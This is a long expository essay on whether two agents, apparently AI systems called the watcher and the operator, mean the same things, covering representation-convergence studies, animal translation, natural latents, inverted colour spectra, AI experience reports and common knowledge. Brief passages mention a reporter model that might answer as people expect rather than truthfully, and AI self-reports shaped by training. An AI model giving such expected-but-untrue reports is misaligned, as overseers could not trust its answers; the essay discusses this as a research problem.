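*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more pictures. With 1,024 pictures, the two lists of ten shared about 1.35 items on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. With 15 million, they shared only 0.08. The ten nearest neighbours in a small collection may not be very near. In a large one, a vision model given a photograph of a car can find cars in the same pose, while a language model given its caption finds cars of the same make. The researchers concluded that the models agree on broad categories but organise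 the details differently.

Part of the difference comes from the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) shortened the captions while keeping the pictures the same, and agreement fell. But Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions didn't produce agreement about fine details.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity by chance. On some measures, the score for two unrelated systems rises with the length of their lists of numbers. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best result. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which picture went with which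 caption, recalculating, and counting only the similarity above what shuffling produced. After this correction, measures of overall structure mostly stopped rising with model size. The models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because they test different things. Comparing ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than comparing ten out of 1,024, and the overlap stays fairly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend by itself when researchers apply it to the best of many layers. When they fixed the layers in advance, the trend in overall structure kept its direction, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

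*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes agreement on relations from agreement on distances. According to Shi and colleagues, its evidence that relations converge across the whole structure came from comparing the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. But they found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this evidence mostly repeats the result of the neighbour test.

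High similarity need not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that untrained ones were more similar than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). Among the trained models, similarity was concentrated in the stages that process the input, and was highest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Two agents could therefore organise what they read in similar ways and still draw different conclusions from it.

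I think the evidence strongly supports shared broad categories but only weakly supports full convergence. Vec2vec's high scores are consistent with this, since it mostly matched text models with each other, and Koepke and colleagues also found that models of the same kind continued to agree in large collections. Comparing inner structure could probably show that the operator's "dog" isn't the watcher's "teapot", but it would be less reliable at showing whether "high-risk" includes mild cases.

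### Translating animals without meeting them

Nobody can record a whale's brain in the detail needed for such a comparison, but researchers can record its calls. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked whether a translator could learn from recordings alone, without matched translations or observations of what the animals were doing.

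Their example uses Welsh in place of whale calls. An English speaker who knows no Welsh has these sentences:

| Welsh | English |
|---|---|
| bwytaodd siarc siarc | sharks eat salmon |
| bwytaodd eog bennog | salmon eat herring |
| bwytaodd siarc eog | sharks eat sharks |
| | herring eat mysidacea |

"Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does the same, so "siarc" is the shark. The shark eats "eog", which must be the salmon, and "eog" eats "bennog", the herring.

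The first Welsh sentence, about a shark that eats sharks, breaks the symmetry between two possible translations. Without it, the other two sentences would mean only that one animal eats a second, which eats a third. The animals could then be the shark, the salmon and the herring, or the salmon, the herring and mysidacea (small crustaceans). Either translation would turn both sentences into true English ones.

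Goldwasser and colleagues proved a bound for randomly generated networks of such facts. With at least 99 per cent probability, the best-fitting translation has an error rate of at most the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

where n is the number of things the English speaker knows about, r is the number that the other language mentions, d is the average number of facts per thing, α measures how far the two languages agree about the facts, and m is the number of sentences. More sentences shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged, so some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited recordings. Richer knowledge reduces it, because a thing with many relations has fewer possible doubles. The result is encouraging for complex languages, but it requires a good model of what the animals might plausibly say, and the researchers tested it only on artificial data.

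Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, suggest testing a translator by having it translate a conversation one turn at a time, then checking whether the result makes more sense in its original order than shuffled. A translator that invents fluent nonsense should do badly, because its sentences won't follow from one another. In trials on invented languages and on human languages with little available data, the scores agreed well with those from ordinary comparisons against correct translations. The method hasn't yet been tried on animals.

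The shuffle test can't detect every mistake. If a translator exchanged "left" and "right" throughout, the conversation would be just as coherent as the correct one. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) argues that no amount of passive observation can rule out a word being matched to the wrong thing. It proposes setting up scenes in which rival translations predict different words, and recording the predictions beforehand. In its experiments with invented vocabularies, this reduced undetected mistranslations to zero under the conditions tested. The two approaches seem compatible, with the shuffle test screening out bad translators and active tests checking what individual words mean.

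### Concepts that any good model must contain

Vec2vec shows that some systems happen to have matching structures. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure in advance that another agent's model contains a concept equivalent to its own, whatever that model looks like. A latent is a variable in an agent's model of the world that the agent does not observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. Two agents can make identical predictions using quite different latents, a form of indeterminacy associated with Quine.

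Suppose both agents observe two things, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probability to every combination of values. Let L be the watcher's latent and M the operator's. Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once an agent knows L, learning X₁ gives it no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) P(X₂ | L).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out L, and so is X₂ alone. In symbols, L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

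A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The theorem assumes that L and M both mediate, meaning that each agent's model fully explains the connection between the two observations. The watcher can then be certain that M determines L, whichever M the operator uses, if and only if L is also redundant.

To prove one direction, suppose L is redundant, so that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Because M mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is known, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Independent quantities that are always equal can't vary, so each value of M fixes the value of L.

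For the other direction, suppose M determines L no matter which latent the operator uses as M. The operator could use X₁ itself, since anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by being told X₁ again. So X₁ must determine L. The operator could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine L too. L therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

### Two weather stations

Imagine two weather stations in the same valley. Each reports whether it is raining there and whether its own battery is low. Rain and the state of each battery are independent, and rain and a low battery each have a probability of one half. Each report then contains one shared bit, the rain, and one private bit, the battery.

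The watcher's latent is the rain. It mediates, because once the watcher knows about the rain, the first station's battery reveals nothing about the second station's report. It is also redundant, since either report is enough to find out whether it is raining. The operator might use any of several latents:

| Operator's latent | Does it mediate? | Does it reveal the rain? | Does the rain reveal it? |
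|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | yes | yes | yes |
| Rain and the first station's battery | yes | yes | no |
| Everything in both reports | yes | yes | no |
| The first station's battery alone | no | no | no |

The theorem covers the first three rows. In each, someone who knew the operator's latent could work out the rain. The reverse doesn't hold, because if the operator uses rain and the first battery together, the watcher's latent doesn't determine the battery, and a guess would be right only half the time. The watcher would have to look at the first station's report again.

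Natural latents don't always exist. If each station wrongly reports the rain on one day in ten, either report alone leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether it is raining. Grouping observations can help. If X₁ and X₂ each contain the reports of 21 such stations with independent errors, the majority in either group will be wrong less than once in 500,000 days, and rain is very nearly a natural latent again.

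Wentworth and Lorell prove that mediation and redundancy need only hold approximately. Once M is known, the remaining uncertainty about L is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first result, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

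The watcher should therefore prefer words for things that an agent could work out from many separate observations, such as rain or the temperature of a room. Lewis argued that some meanings are more eligible than others because of how the world is. Natural latents make a similar idea precise, at least for agents that predict the same observations.

### What a match cannot settle

The theorem assumes that the agents already agree on what they are observing. Both must divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂ and expect the same combinations. If the operator's "first station" is in another valley, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the watcher can't find this out from the theorem. The watcher would need an independent way to establish that the agents share observations, as the auditor of the software agents did.

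The guarantee also doesn't help with the stolen diamond. If the only observations are camera pictures, and a fake picture can look exactly like a real one, no picture determines whether the diamond is there. The diamond's presence is then not redundant, so nothing guarantees that another agent's model contains it.

Even when a translation must exist, somebody still has to find it. The operator might store the rain as 1 for dry and 0 for wet, or spread it over thousands of numbers. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would have the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. The theorem gives no method for doing this and no indication of how long it would take.

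Finally, two structures can match perfectly even though they represent different things. Three states separated by distances of 3, 4 and 5 could stand for animals in one system and villages in another. Such a coincidence is very unlikely with hundreds of items, but Oscar and Twin Oscar match in every detail and still refer to different liquids. In a related criticism of the Platonic hypothesis, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that researchers may mistake a correlation for a representation if they have no account of what gives a state its content. To find out whether the three states represent animals or villages, the technician would have to see what causes the system to enter them, or what it does next.

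## Checking whether experiences match

The technician might know what caused each of the operator's states and still not know what those states were like for the operator. Two people can apply "red" to the same things, draw the same conclusions from it and stop at the same traffic lights, and still wonder whether red looks the same to both of them.

### Violets and marigolds

In another part of his *Essay*, Locke imagined two men with differently built eyes. A violet gave one man the idea that a marigold gave the other, and vice versa. Both would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and each could sort flowers as well as the other. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, because one man's mind can't pass into another's body to see how things look from there. He doubted that people really differ in this way and wrote that there were many reasons for his doubt, but he left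 them out as beside his present business.

Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen retells it with a tomato that looks to one person the way fresh grass looks to another. The inversion permutes experiences without changing what words refer to. Both of Locke's men use "blue" for the colour of violets, because they learned the word from people who were looking at the same flowers. Pointing at flowers together, or tracing how each man learned the word, would therefore show that they agree.

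### Which swaps would show

Asking the two men about more than names might reveal that they see colours differently. Some colours resemble each other more than others do, and yellow is lighter than blue. Suppose a man has blue and yellow swapped but sees black and white normally. A lemon looks blue to him, so he says it is more like coal than like white paper, while everyone else says the opposite.

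No one would notice if he had black and white swapped as well. To him, the lemon would look blue, the paper black and the coal white. Since blue is closer to black than to white, he would say the lemon is more like the paper than the coal, as everyone else does.

| Swap | Lemon looks | White paper looks | Coal looks | He says the lemon is more like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yellow | white | black | the paper |
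| Blue with yellow | blue | white | black | the coal |
| Blue with yellow, and black with white | blue | black | white | the paper |
| Red with green | yellow | white | black | the paper |

The psychologist Stephen Palmer examined such swaps in *Color, consciousness, and the isomorphism constraint* (1999). He concluded that reversing the order of colors in the spectrum would be detectable. For example, blue things would look orange, but people see orange as a mixture of red and yellow and pure blue as unmixed. Palmer found three swaps that might escape detection: swapping red with green, swapping both blue with yellow and black with white, and swapping all three pairs at once.

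Colour categories might reveal that someone sees red and green swapped. To this person, a tennis ball would look orange and an orange would look yellowish green. English has an everyday word for orange but none for yellowish green. If people single out orange because it looks distinctive, this person should feel that tennis balls, rather than oranges, have a colour that deserves its own name. But he may have learned from English which colours to treat as distinctive.

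The red-green swap may occur naturally. In the two common forms of severe red-green colour blindness, two kinds of light-sensitive cell in the eye contain the same pigment. A man who inherited both forms might have the two pigments exchanged instead. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin argued that such men could see red where others see green and still pass every colour test. One genetic model puts their number at about 14 in 10,000. However, their brains may adjust to the exchanged signals as they develop, so that they see colours like anyone else.

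Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, measured how lopsided human colour judgements are. They used nine vivid hues that another team had chosen at equal steps around a colour circle. In a simple geometric model of colour, rotating or flipping the circle leaves the distances between the hues unchanged. A program that matches two sets of colours by distance alone therefore can't distinguish the true match from a rotated or flipped one, and 64 times as much searching hardly helped. With real viewers' judgements of the same hues, the program found the true match in 62 per cent of runs after a short search and in all of them after a long one. If one of the nine hues is pure red, one of the flips swaps red with green and leaves blue in place, so this result is some evidence against the first of Palmer's three swaps.

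But lopsidedness can expose only a rearrangement of the colours that people ordinarily experience. Someone whose experiences were unlike anyone else's, but arranged in the same pattern, would give the same answers to every question about similarity. Under Palmer's isomorphism constraint, behaviour can show how a person's colour experiences are related to one another, but not what they are like apart from those relations.

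### Ninety-three colours without labels

*Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston et al., 2025) compared these relations in 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had a red-green deficiency. Participants saw pairs of colours from a set of 93 and rated how different they looked. The researchers turned the ratings into distances and used the Gromov–Wasserstein method to match groups of people, without using labels to show which colour was which.

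Earlier studies usually compared two people's ratings of the same red card. This assumes that red for one corresponds to red for the other, which is the point in question. Matching the ratings without this assumption could reveal a swap that changed the pattern of similarities, perhaps by pairing one group's reds with the other group's greens.

The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time. They compared 20 random pairs of groups for each row of the table and averaged the results:

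| Groups compared | Correct at first choice | Correct within three | Correct within five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

A first-choice score of 51 per cent is better than it sounds, because some of the 93 colours are very similar. When Xu and Kanan matched them, the program always mixed up at least one pair of near-identical shades, but none of its matches was badly wrong.

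Typical and colour-blind viewers couldn't be matched, even though their distances for the same pairs of colours correlated at 0.66. This is probably because reds and greens are close together for colour-blind viewers and far apart for typical ones. In Kawakita and colleagues' simulations, a correlation of about 0.7 could occur with anything from an almost perfect match to one no better than chance.

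Kawakita and colleagues think two people's structures can match even if their experiences differ, but they conjecture that people whose structures don't match must have different experiences. This is plausible for colour-blind people, to whom reds and greens evidently look more alike. It is less safe in general, because ratings can differ for reasons other than different experiences.

Moriguchi and colleagues reported that children's colour structures resemble adults' but change subtly with age. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, reproduced these changes by adding random error to adults' ratings, with more error for younger ages. Ratings ran from 1 to 4, so errors on a pair that adults rate 1 can only raise the average. If a three-year-old answers at random a fifth of the time, the average for that pair becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3, even if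 the child sees the colours exactly as an adult does.

Bosten and Franklin also object that similarity ratings can't isolate experience, since a difference in ratings could arise in the eye, in the nerves leading from it or in several parts of the brain. They were criticising the study of children, but the objection also applies to the ratings used by Kawakita and colleagues, who themselves warn that people may partly be rating their concepts of the colours rather than how the colours look.

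### From groups to individuals

Locke asked about two men, and comparing group averages can't answer his question. If one person in ten had a swap that changed their ratings, each group of 128 would include about 13 such people. They would shift both averages in much the same way, so the groups would still match. In a University of Tokyo press release, the team acknowledged that "we could not say anything about individual differences". Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

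People differ in how similar they judge colours to be. Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, collected similarity judgements of 58 colours and built a separate map of colour space for each participant. A person's own map predicted their remaining judgements better than other people's maps or a standard colour space did. The maps fell into two clusters, one with more distinct colour categories and one with a more continuous range of colours.

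In 2026 Togashi and colleagues, including two members of the Kawakita team, followed up with a preprint on matching individuals. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites it as *Robust individual alignment of color qualia structures*. According to its subtitle, the preprint proposes classifying people's divergent colour experiences by structure. Matching individuals removes the problem with averages, but the isomorphism constraint applies to two people as much as to two groups.

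Individual differences also raise a problem about what counts as the same experience. According to Allen, the hypothesis behind this research is that two people have the same experiences if and only if their experiences have the same overall structure. But a colour's place in the structure depends on its relations to all the other colours. Allen objects that someone who sees red differently from you must therefore see every other colour differently too, and that all their colours could differ from yours even if the overall structure were the same.

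A reasonable answer to the first part of the objection is that sameness can come in degrees, as Simpson proposed for beliefs, and a small difference in one person's reds need not make their blues very different from yours. The second part, that a shared structure is not enough for shared experience, is harder to answer because another round of similarity ratings would reveal only more structure.

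### A match with GPT-4

An earlier experiment by the same team makes that denial more credible. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave the 93 colours to two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and a March 2023 version of GPT-4. The models received the colours only as the text codes that web designers use, such as FF0000 for pure red, and rated how similar they were. The researchers then matched these ratings with those of the typical viewers.

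| Compared with typical viewers | Correlation | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Distances in the LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Distances in the RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |

GPT-4 got 85 of the 93 colours right. The last two rows suggest that it wasn't simply calculating distances from the codes, because neither of these standard measures of colour distance matched people much better than chance. Presumably it drew on what people have written about colours. A version of GPT-4 that could process images did almost as well with patches of colour.

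The score of 91.4 per cent doesn't mean that GPT-4 resembles people more closely than they resemble one another. In 2024 the researchers averaged the ratings of all 426 typical viewers, so each pair of colours had up to about 16 ratings. In the later study's groups of 128, each pair had fewer than five, so the averages were much less precise.

Even so, the result is a problem for the view that a structural match establishes shared experience. That view would imply that GPT-4 sees colours much as typical people do and that a colour-blind person does not. Neither Kawakita and colleagues nor Allen draws that conclusion. People's ratings presumably come from seeing the colours, but a model can produce similar ratings by learning from text written by people who saw them. The ratings alone can't show which of these happened.

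The match between people is still some evidence of shared experience, because a mismatch would have counted against it. But the main reason to think that red looks much the same to two typical viewers is that they have similar eyes and brains and a common ancestry, and nobody has found a difference between them that would explain swapped colours. GPT-4 has none of these similarities to people.

### Reading colours from other people's brains

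The neuroscientists Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels looked for such similarities directly. According to Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, they recorded activity in the visual brain areas of 15 people who were looking at shades of red, green and yellow. They could then predict which colour a person was looking at by comparing that person's brain activity with other people's. They published the results in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in September 2025.

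According to ZME Science, Bannert cautioned that the study can't establish whether red looks alike to two different people. He thought the new finding was that some sensory aspects of an experience are common to different people's brains. Bartels similarly said that the results can't show how it feels to see red, Science News reports.

To infer from brain activity that two people have similar experiences, we have to assume that similar activity in similar brains produces similar experiences. This assumption is reasonable, but to test it by comparing two people, a researcher would need to know what both of them experience, which is what the comparison was meant to find out.

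Experiments on one person avoid part of this difficulty. If a surgeon altered a patient's visual system and grass began to look red, the patient could say so. Palmer thought such interventions held the most promise for a science of colour experience, though he still thought objective knowledge of another person's experience was impossible.

Some differences in experience do show up in conversation. In 2015 a photograph of a striped dress looked blue and black to some people and white and gold to others. According to Bartels, in Smithsonian Magazine, the brain calculates colours partly from the lighting, and different people's brains made the calculation differently. People noticed the difference because they described the same photograph in different words, whereas the people in Locke's case use the same words.

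### The beetle and the diary

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought the puzzle depends on a mistaken picture of how words for experiences work. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagined that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might all contain different things, the contents might keep changing, or some boxes might be empty. Wittgenstein argued that if people still had a use for the word "beetle", it could not be to name what was in the box, and the contents would be irrelevant to that use.

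A second example concerns whether a person could give a word a private meaning. Wittgenstein imagined someone keeping a diary about a recurring sensation and writing "S" on each day it occurs. The diarist can't define "S" in other words, so he concentrates on the sensation and tries to memorize the connection. When he later has a sensation and writes "S" again, the entry is correct only if the sensation is the same as the first one, but he can check this only against his impression that it is. Whatever seems right to him will be right, and Wittgenstein concluded that it makes no sense to speak of "right" here. He compared checking one such memory against another to buying several copies of the morning paper to confirm that its reports are true.

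The diary becomes useful if the diarist notices that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S". He can then report a rise without an instrument, and other people can check whether he is right. But it no longer matters whether he identified the sensation correctly each time, as long as his entries coincide with the rises.

If Wittgenstein is right, two agents that want to know whether they mean the same thing by "red" need to check whether they use the word in the same way, which they can do with lamps, switches and paint samples. They don't have to compare their experiences. Locke's two men would then mean the same thing by "blue", whatever violets look like to each of them.

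Many philosophers accept this about the word but still think there is a further fact about the experience. They think experiences are real but hard to compare, and the colour studies give them some support. One beetle in each box gives people nothing to compare, but someone with 93 can say which of their own beetles look alike, and other people can compare those answers with theirs. The relations among the beetles are then public, and only what those relations don't capture drops out of consideration.

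*Principal bundle geometry of qualia* proposes a two-stage test, first for a kind of processing assumed to be shared by all people, and then for a learned structure expected to vary from person to person. The second stage is meant to measure how alike two people are, without trying to prove that they are equivalent.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued for the further fact by starting from changes within one person. Here is a version of his argument.

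1. Ann and Ben both call grass green.
2. One morning Ann wakes to find that grass looks the way tomatoes used to look. She is alarmed and says so.
3. Over the years she gets used to the change and calls grass green again without thinking, though she remembers how it used to look.
4. Ben's experience of grass has not changed at all.
5. Ann's experience of grass before the change was different from her experience after it, so Ben's can't match both. At one time or the other they had different experiences while using the same words.

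The argument assumes that it makes sense to say that two people's experiences match or differ, which a follower of Wittgenstein could reject. Daniel Dennett attacked the step that relies on Ann's memory. He pointed out that a surgeon could produce the same complaint by rewiring the path from her eyes or by altering her memory of how things used to look. Ann couldn't tell by introspection which had happened. Like the diarist, she would have only her own impression to go on.

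Dennett's objection shows that Ann could be wrong about whether her experience has changed, but not that there is nothing for her to be wrong about. A scan of her brain might reveal which operation she had. Wittgenstein himself said of a sensation that it was "not a something, but not a nothing either". His argument is very convincing as an account of what "red" means in a shared language, but less so as a reason to stop asking about experiences. For example, a doctor who asks whether an injection hurts wants to know more than whether the patient uses "hurt" correctly.

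### When a language model reports an experience

The similarity ratings suggest that a language model's statement that red looks warm to it is weak evidence of experience, since GPT-4 produced human-like answers about 93 colours from text codes. A model that has learned from millions of human descriptions of colour would probably write that red looks warm whether or not it experienced anything. Its denials are no better as evidence, because developers can train a model to say that it has no experiences. Kawakita and colleagues say they do not claim that language models are conscious or have the same experiences as people.

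In 2017 Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner suggested making such reports more informative by keeping an AI system away from everything people have said about consciousness, then seeing whether it came up with the idea by itself. A system that did so could not simply have copied it. The method hardly suits models that learn from large amounts of human writing, because people constantly mention what they see and feel.

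Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed another approach in 2023, which is to train a model to answer questions about itself that developers can check, such as what it would do in a given situation, and then ask it about experience. If the model had learned to examine its own states, that ability might carry over to the new questions. But this approach has the same problem as training the reporter to answer questions about the diamond. A model that examined its own states and a model that predicted what people would expect it to say could both pass the training questions, and nobody has independent answers about experience to check their later answers against.

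Wittgenstein would probably have begun with the behavior that surrounds the words. He suggested that when a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him to say "it hurts" instead. We understand a stranger's "it hurts" partly because we have seen people wince and hold an injured hand. A language model can learn the sentence without ever having cried in pain.

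## Confirming to each other that the check succeeded

Suppose the watcher has compared the operator's verdicts with its own on a large random sample and is satisfied that they both use "ba" for red. The operator hasn't seen the results, so it may refuse to act on "ba" if a wrong switch position could wreck the boiler. The watcher can send it the results, but won't know whether they arrived or whether the operator understood them.

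### Two generals and a messenger

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) studies what agents can learn about each other's knowledge by exchanging messages. Its main example is a puzzle that Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley where the enemy is waiting. If both attack at once they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour to get across and may get lost or be captured, but on this night he gets through every time.

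1. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and B receives it. B knows about the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows.
2. B sends back an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows. But B can't tell whether it arrived, and if it didn't, A will stay in camp, so B won't attack yet.
3. A acknowledges the acknowledgement. That settles B's doubt, but A can't tell whether this message arrived, and if it didn't, B will stay in camp.
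4. B sends another acknowledgement, and now he is the one who can't tell whether his message arrived.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan guaranteed one after a fixed number of deliveries, and take the smallest number that works. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, so a smaller number would have worked, which is a contradiction. The smallest number can't be zero, because without any messages B would never hear of the attack.

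What the generals need is common knowledge of the attack. Both must know about it, both must know that both know, and so on without end. If Eφ means that everyone knows the fact φ, and Cφ means that φ is common knowledge, then

Cφ = Eφ and EEφ and EEEφ and …

Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowing that the other knows. Halpern and Moses proved that under any plan that works, the attack is common knowledge when it begins. They also proved that when messages can fail to arrive, no fact becomes common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages. So under a plan that never lets one general attack alone, neither general will ever attack.

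The extra levels can matter even when everybody knows the fact. In another puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no, but when he asks again, both say yes. Alice has reasoned that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes the first time. She couldn't have reasoned this way without the announcement, because before it she didn't know that Bob knew anybody was muddy.

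Guaranteed delivery isn't enough either if the timing is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and the sender can't tell which. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver doesn't know when that second began, so each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second, and infinitely many levels would take forever. If every message took exactly one second, or the sender could write the time on it from a shared clock, both agents would reach all the levels together.

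Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, even people can't gain common knowledge of a new fact, because no two people take in an announcement at exactly the same moment. But few tasks require perfect simultaneity or complete certainty. General A could decide to attack whatever happens and send three messengers, and B could attack if any of them arrives. If each messenger independently has a one in ten chance of being captured, A will attack alone once in 1,000 times on average.

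### Whether the word arrived and what it meant

Sending more messengers won't help if A uses "dawn" to mean first light and B uses it to mean sunrise. Even if every message arrives and B agrees to attack at dawn, A will attack alone, perhaps half an hour before B.

A perfect channel with exact timing could make it common knowledge that A sent the word "dawn", but not that he meant first light, because B would have received the same signal if A had meant sunrise. The generals are also in more danger than with an unreliable messenger. A general waiting for an acknowledgement knows it hasn't arrived and doesn't attack. Here both generals believe that B has understood, so neither has a reason to send another message.

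Asking B to say "understood" doesn't help much. He might mean that the message arrived, that he thinks he knows what A meant, or that he agrees to the plan. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau et al., 2022) describes a travel agent who asked a customer, Y. Bassok, for his first initial and last name. When he began with "Y", she heard "why" and explained that the reservation required it. He told her that Y was his initial and spelled his surname letter by letter. She replied "OK", but issued the ticket in the name of Y. Bass. She had evidently heard the last two letters as "OK?", and he had taken her "OK" as confirmation.

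Common knowledge of a word's meaning usually has to come from outside the conversation. Halpern and Moses cite two sources that Clark and Marshall described in 1981. One is membership of a community, such as licensed drivers, who share the meaning of a red traffic light. The other is being present together when something happens. If both generals had attended an academy that taught "dawn" as first light, A could rely on that training rather than on B's reply.

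### Good enough for the purpose

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) explain how people avoid sending endless acknowledgements. By "grounding" they mean the way partners confirm that they have understood each other, not tying symbols to the world. They propose that partners carry on until both believe the listener has understood well enough for what they are doing. If the generals only wanted to meet for breakfast, half an hour's difference over "dawn" would hardly matter.

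On this account, a speaker presents an utterance and the partner gives some evidence of having understood it. Clark and Brennan describe three common forms of evidence:

- an acknowledgement, such as "uh huh" or a nod;
- a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question;
- continued attention, such as looking at the speaker without seeming puzzled.

If every acknowledgement needed its own acknowledgement, the partners would never finish. They can stop because a relevant next turn shows how the partner took the last remark and also moves the conversation on. In one recorded conversation, one person reads out part of a book's number, "F six two". The other repeats it, the first says yes, and the second ends the exchange by saying thank you. Continued attention needs no acknowledgement because it isn't a separate message.

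These forms of evidence differ in how well they check meaning. People can nod even when they have misunderstood. A next turn is better evidence because it can reveal a mistake. In a Marx Brothers joke, Groucho tells Chico, "I want you to meet Mr. Jones," and Chico asks where, which shows that he didn't take "meet" to mean being introduced. But this works only if the two meanings call for different replies. B's answer that his men will be ready fits both first light and sunrise.

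People ask for more confirmation when an error would have serious consequences. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers read the number back more than 70 per cent of the time. When it matters who or what a speaker is referring to, listeners point at the thing or describe it differently. For example, when one speaker mentioned "that young gentleman from the park", his partner asked whether he meant Joe Wright. The medium affects how easily people can confirm that they understand. A spoken "okay" takes no effort and can come at the right moment, whereas a typed one is hard to time and may interrupt.

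### How often people ask each other

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, recorded informal conversations among families and friends in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Argentine Sign Language and Siwu, a language of Ghana. They looked for repairs that the listener starts, in which the listener signals a problem and the original speaker fixes it. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 such signals, or one every 1.4 minutes. All the languages had the same three basic types, which made up 92 per cent of cases on average:

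| Type of signal | Example | What the speaker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | that there was a problem |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | which part caused it |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | how the listener took it |

*Is "Huh?" a Universal Word?* shows that some form of "huh?" exists in 31 languages around the world. Listeners tend to ask something more specific when they can. Dingemanse and colleagues estimate that listeners who signal a problem use an open request like "huh?" 39 per cent of the time in good conditions, but 78 per cent when noise has interfered. If an open request doesn't solve the problem, the next request is usually more specific.

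Of the three types, the restricted offer is the best check on meaning, because the speaker can reject the listener's interpretation. If B had asked "At sunrise?", A would have discovered the difference at once.

The rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes is evidence that people monitor their understanding closely, but it doesn't measure how often they misunderstand each other. Many of the problems were failures to hear. The count includes only trouble that somebody noticed, so it would have missed the agent's final mistake about Bassok's name. People may also notice trouble without resolving it. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* finds that users of that site often initiate repairs but often leave them uncompleted.

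### Differences that people don't notice

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for differences that ordinary conversation might not reveal. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States, half to judge animals and half to judge politicians. Each person judging animals had one target, such as a finch, and saw 36 pairs of other animals. For each pair, such as a whale and a penguin, they chose the animal more similar to the target. Each pair appeared twice, and people gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain most of the differences between them. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer.

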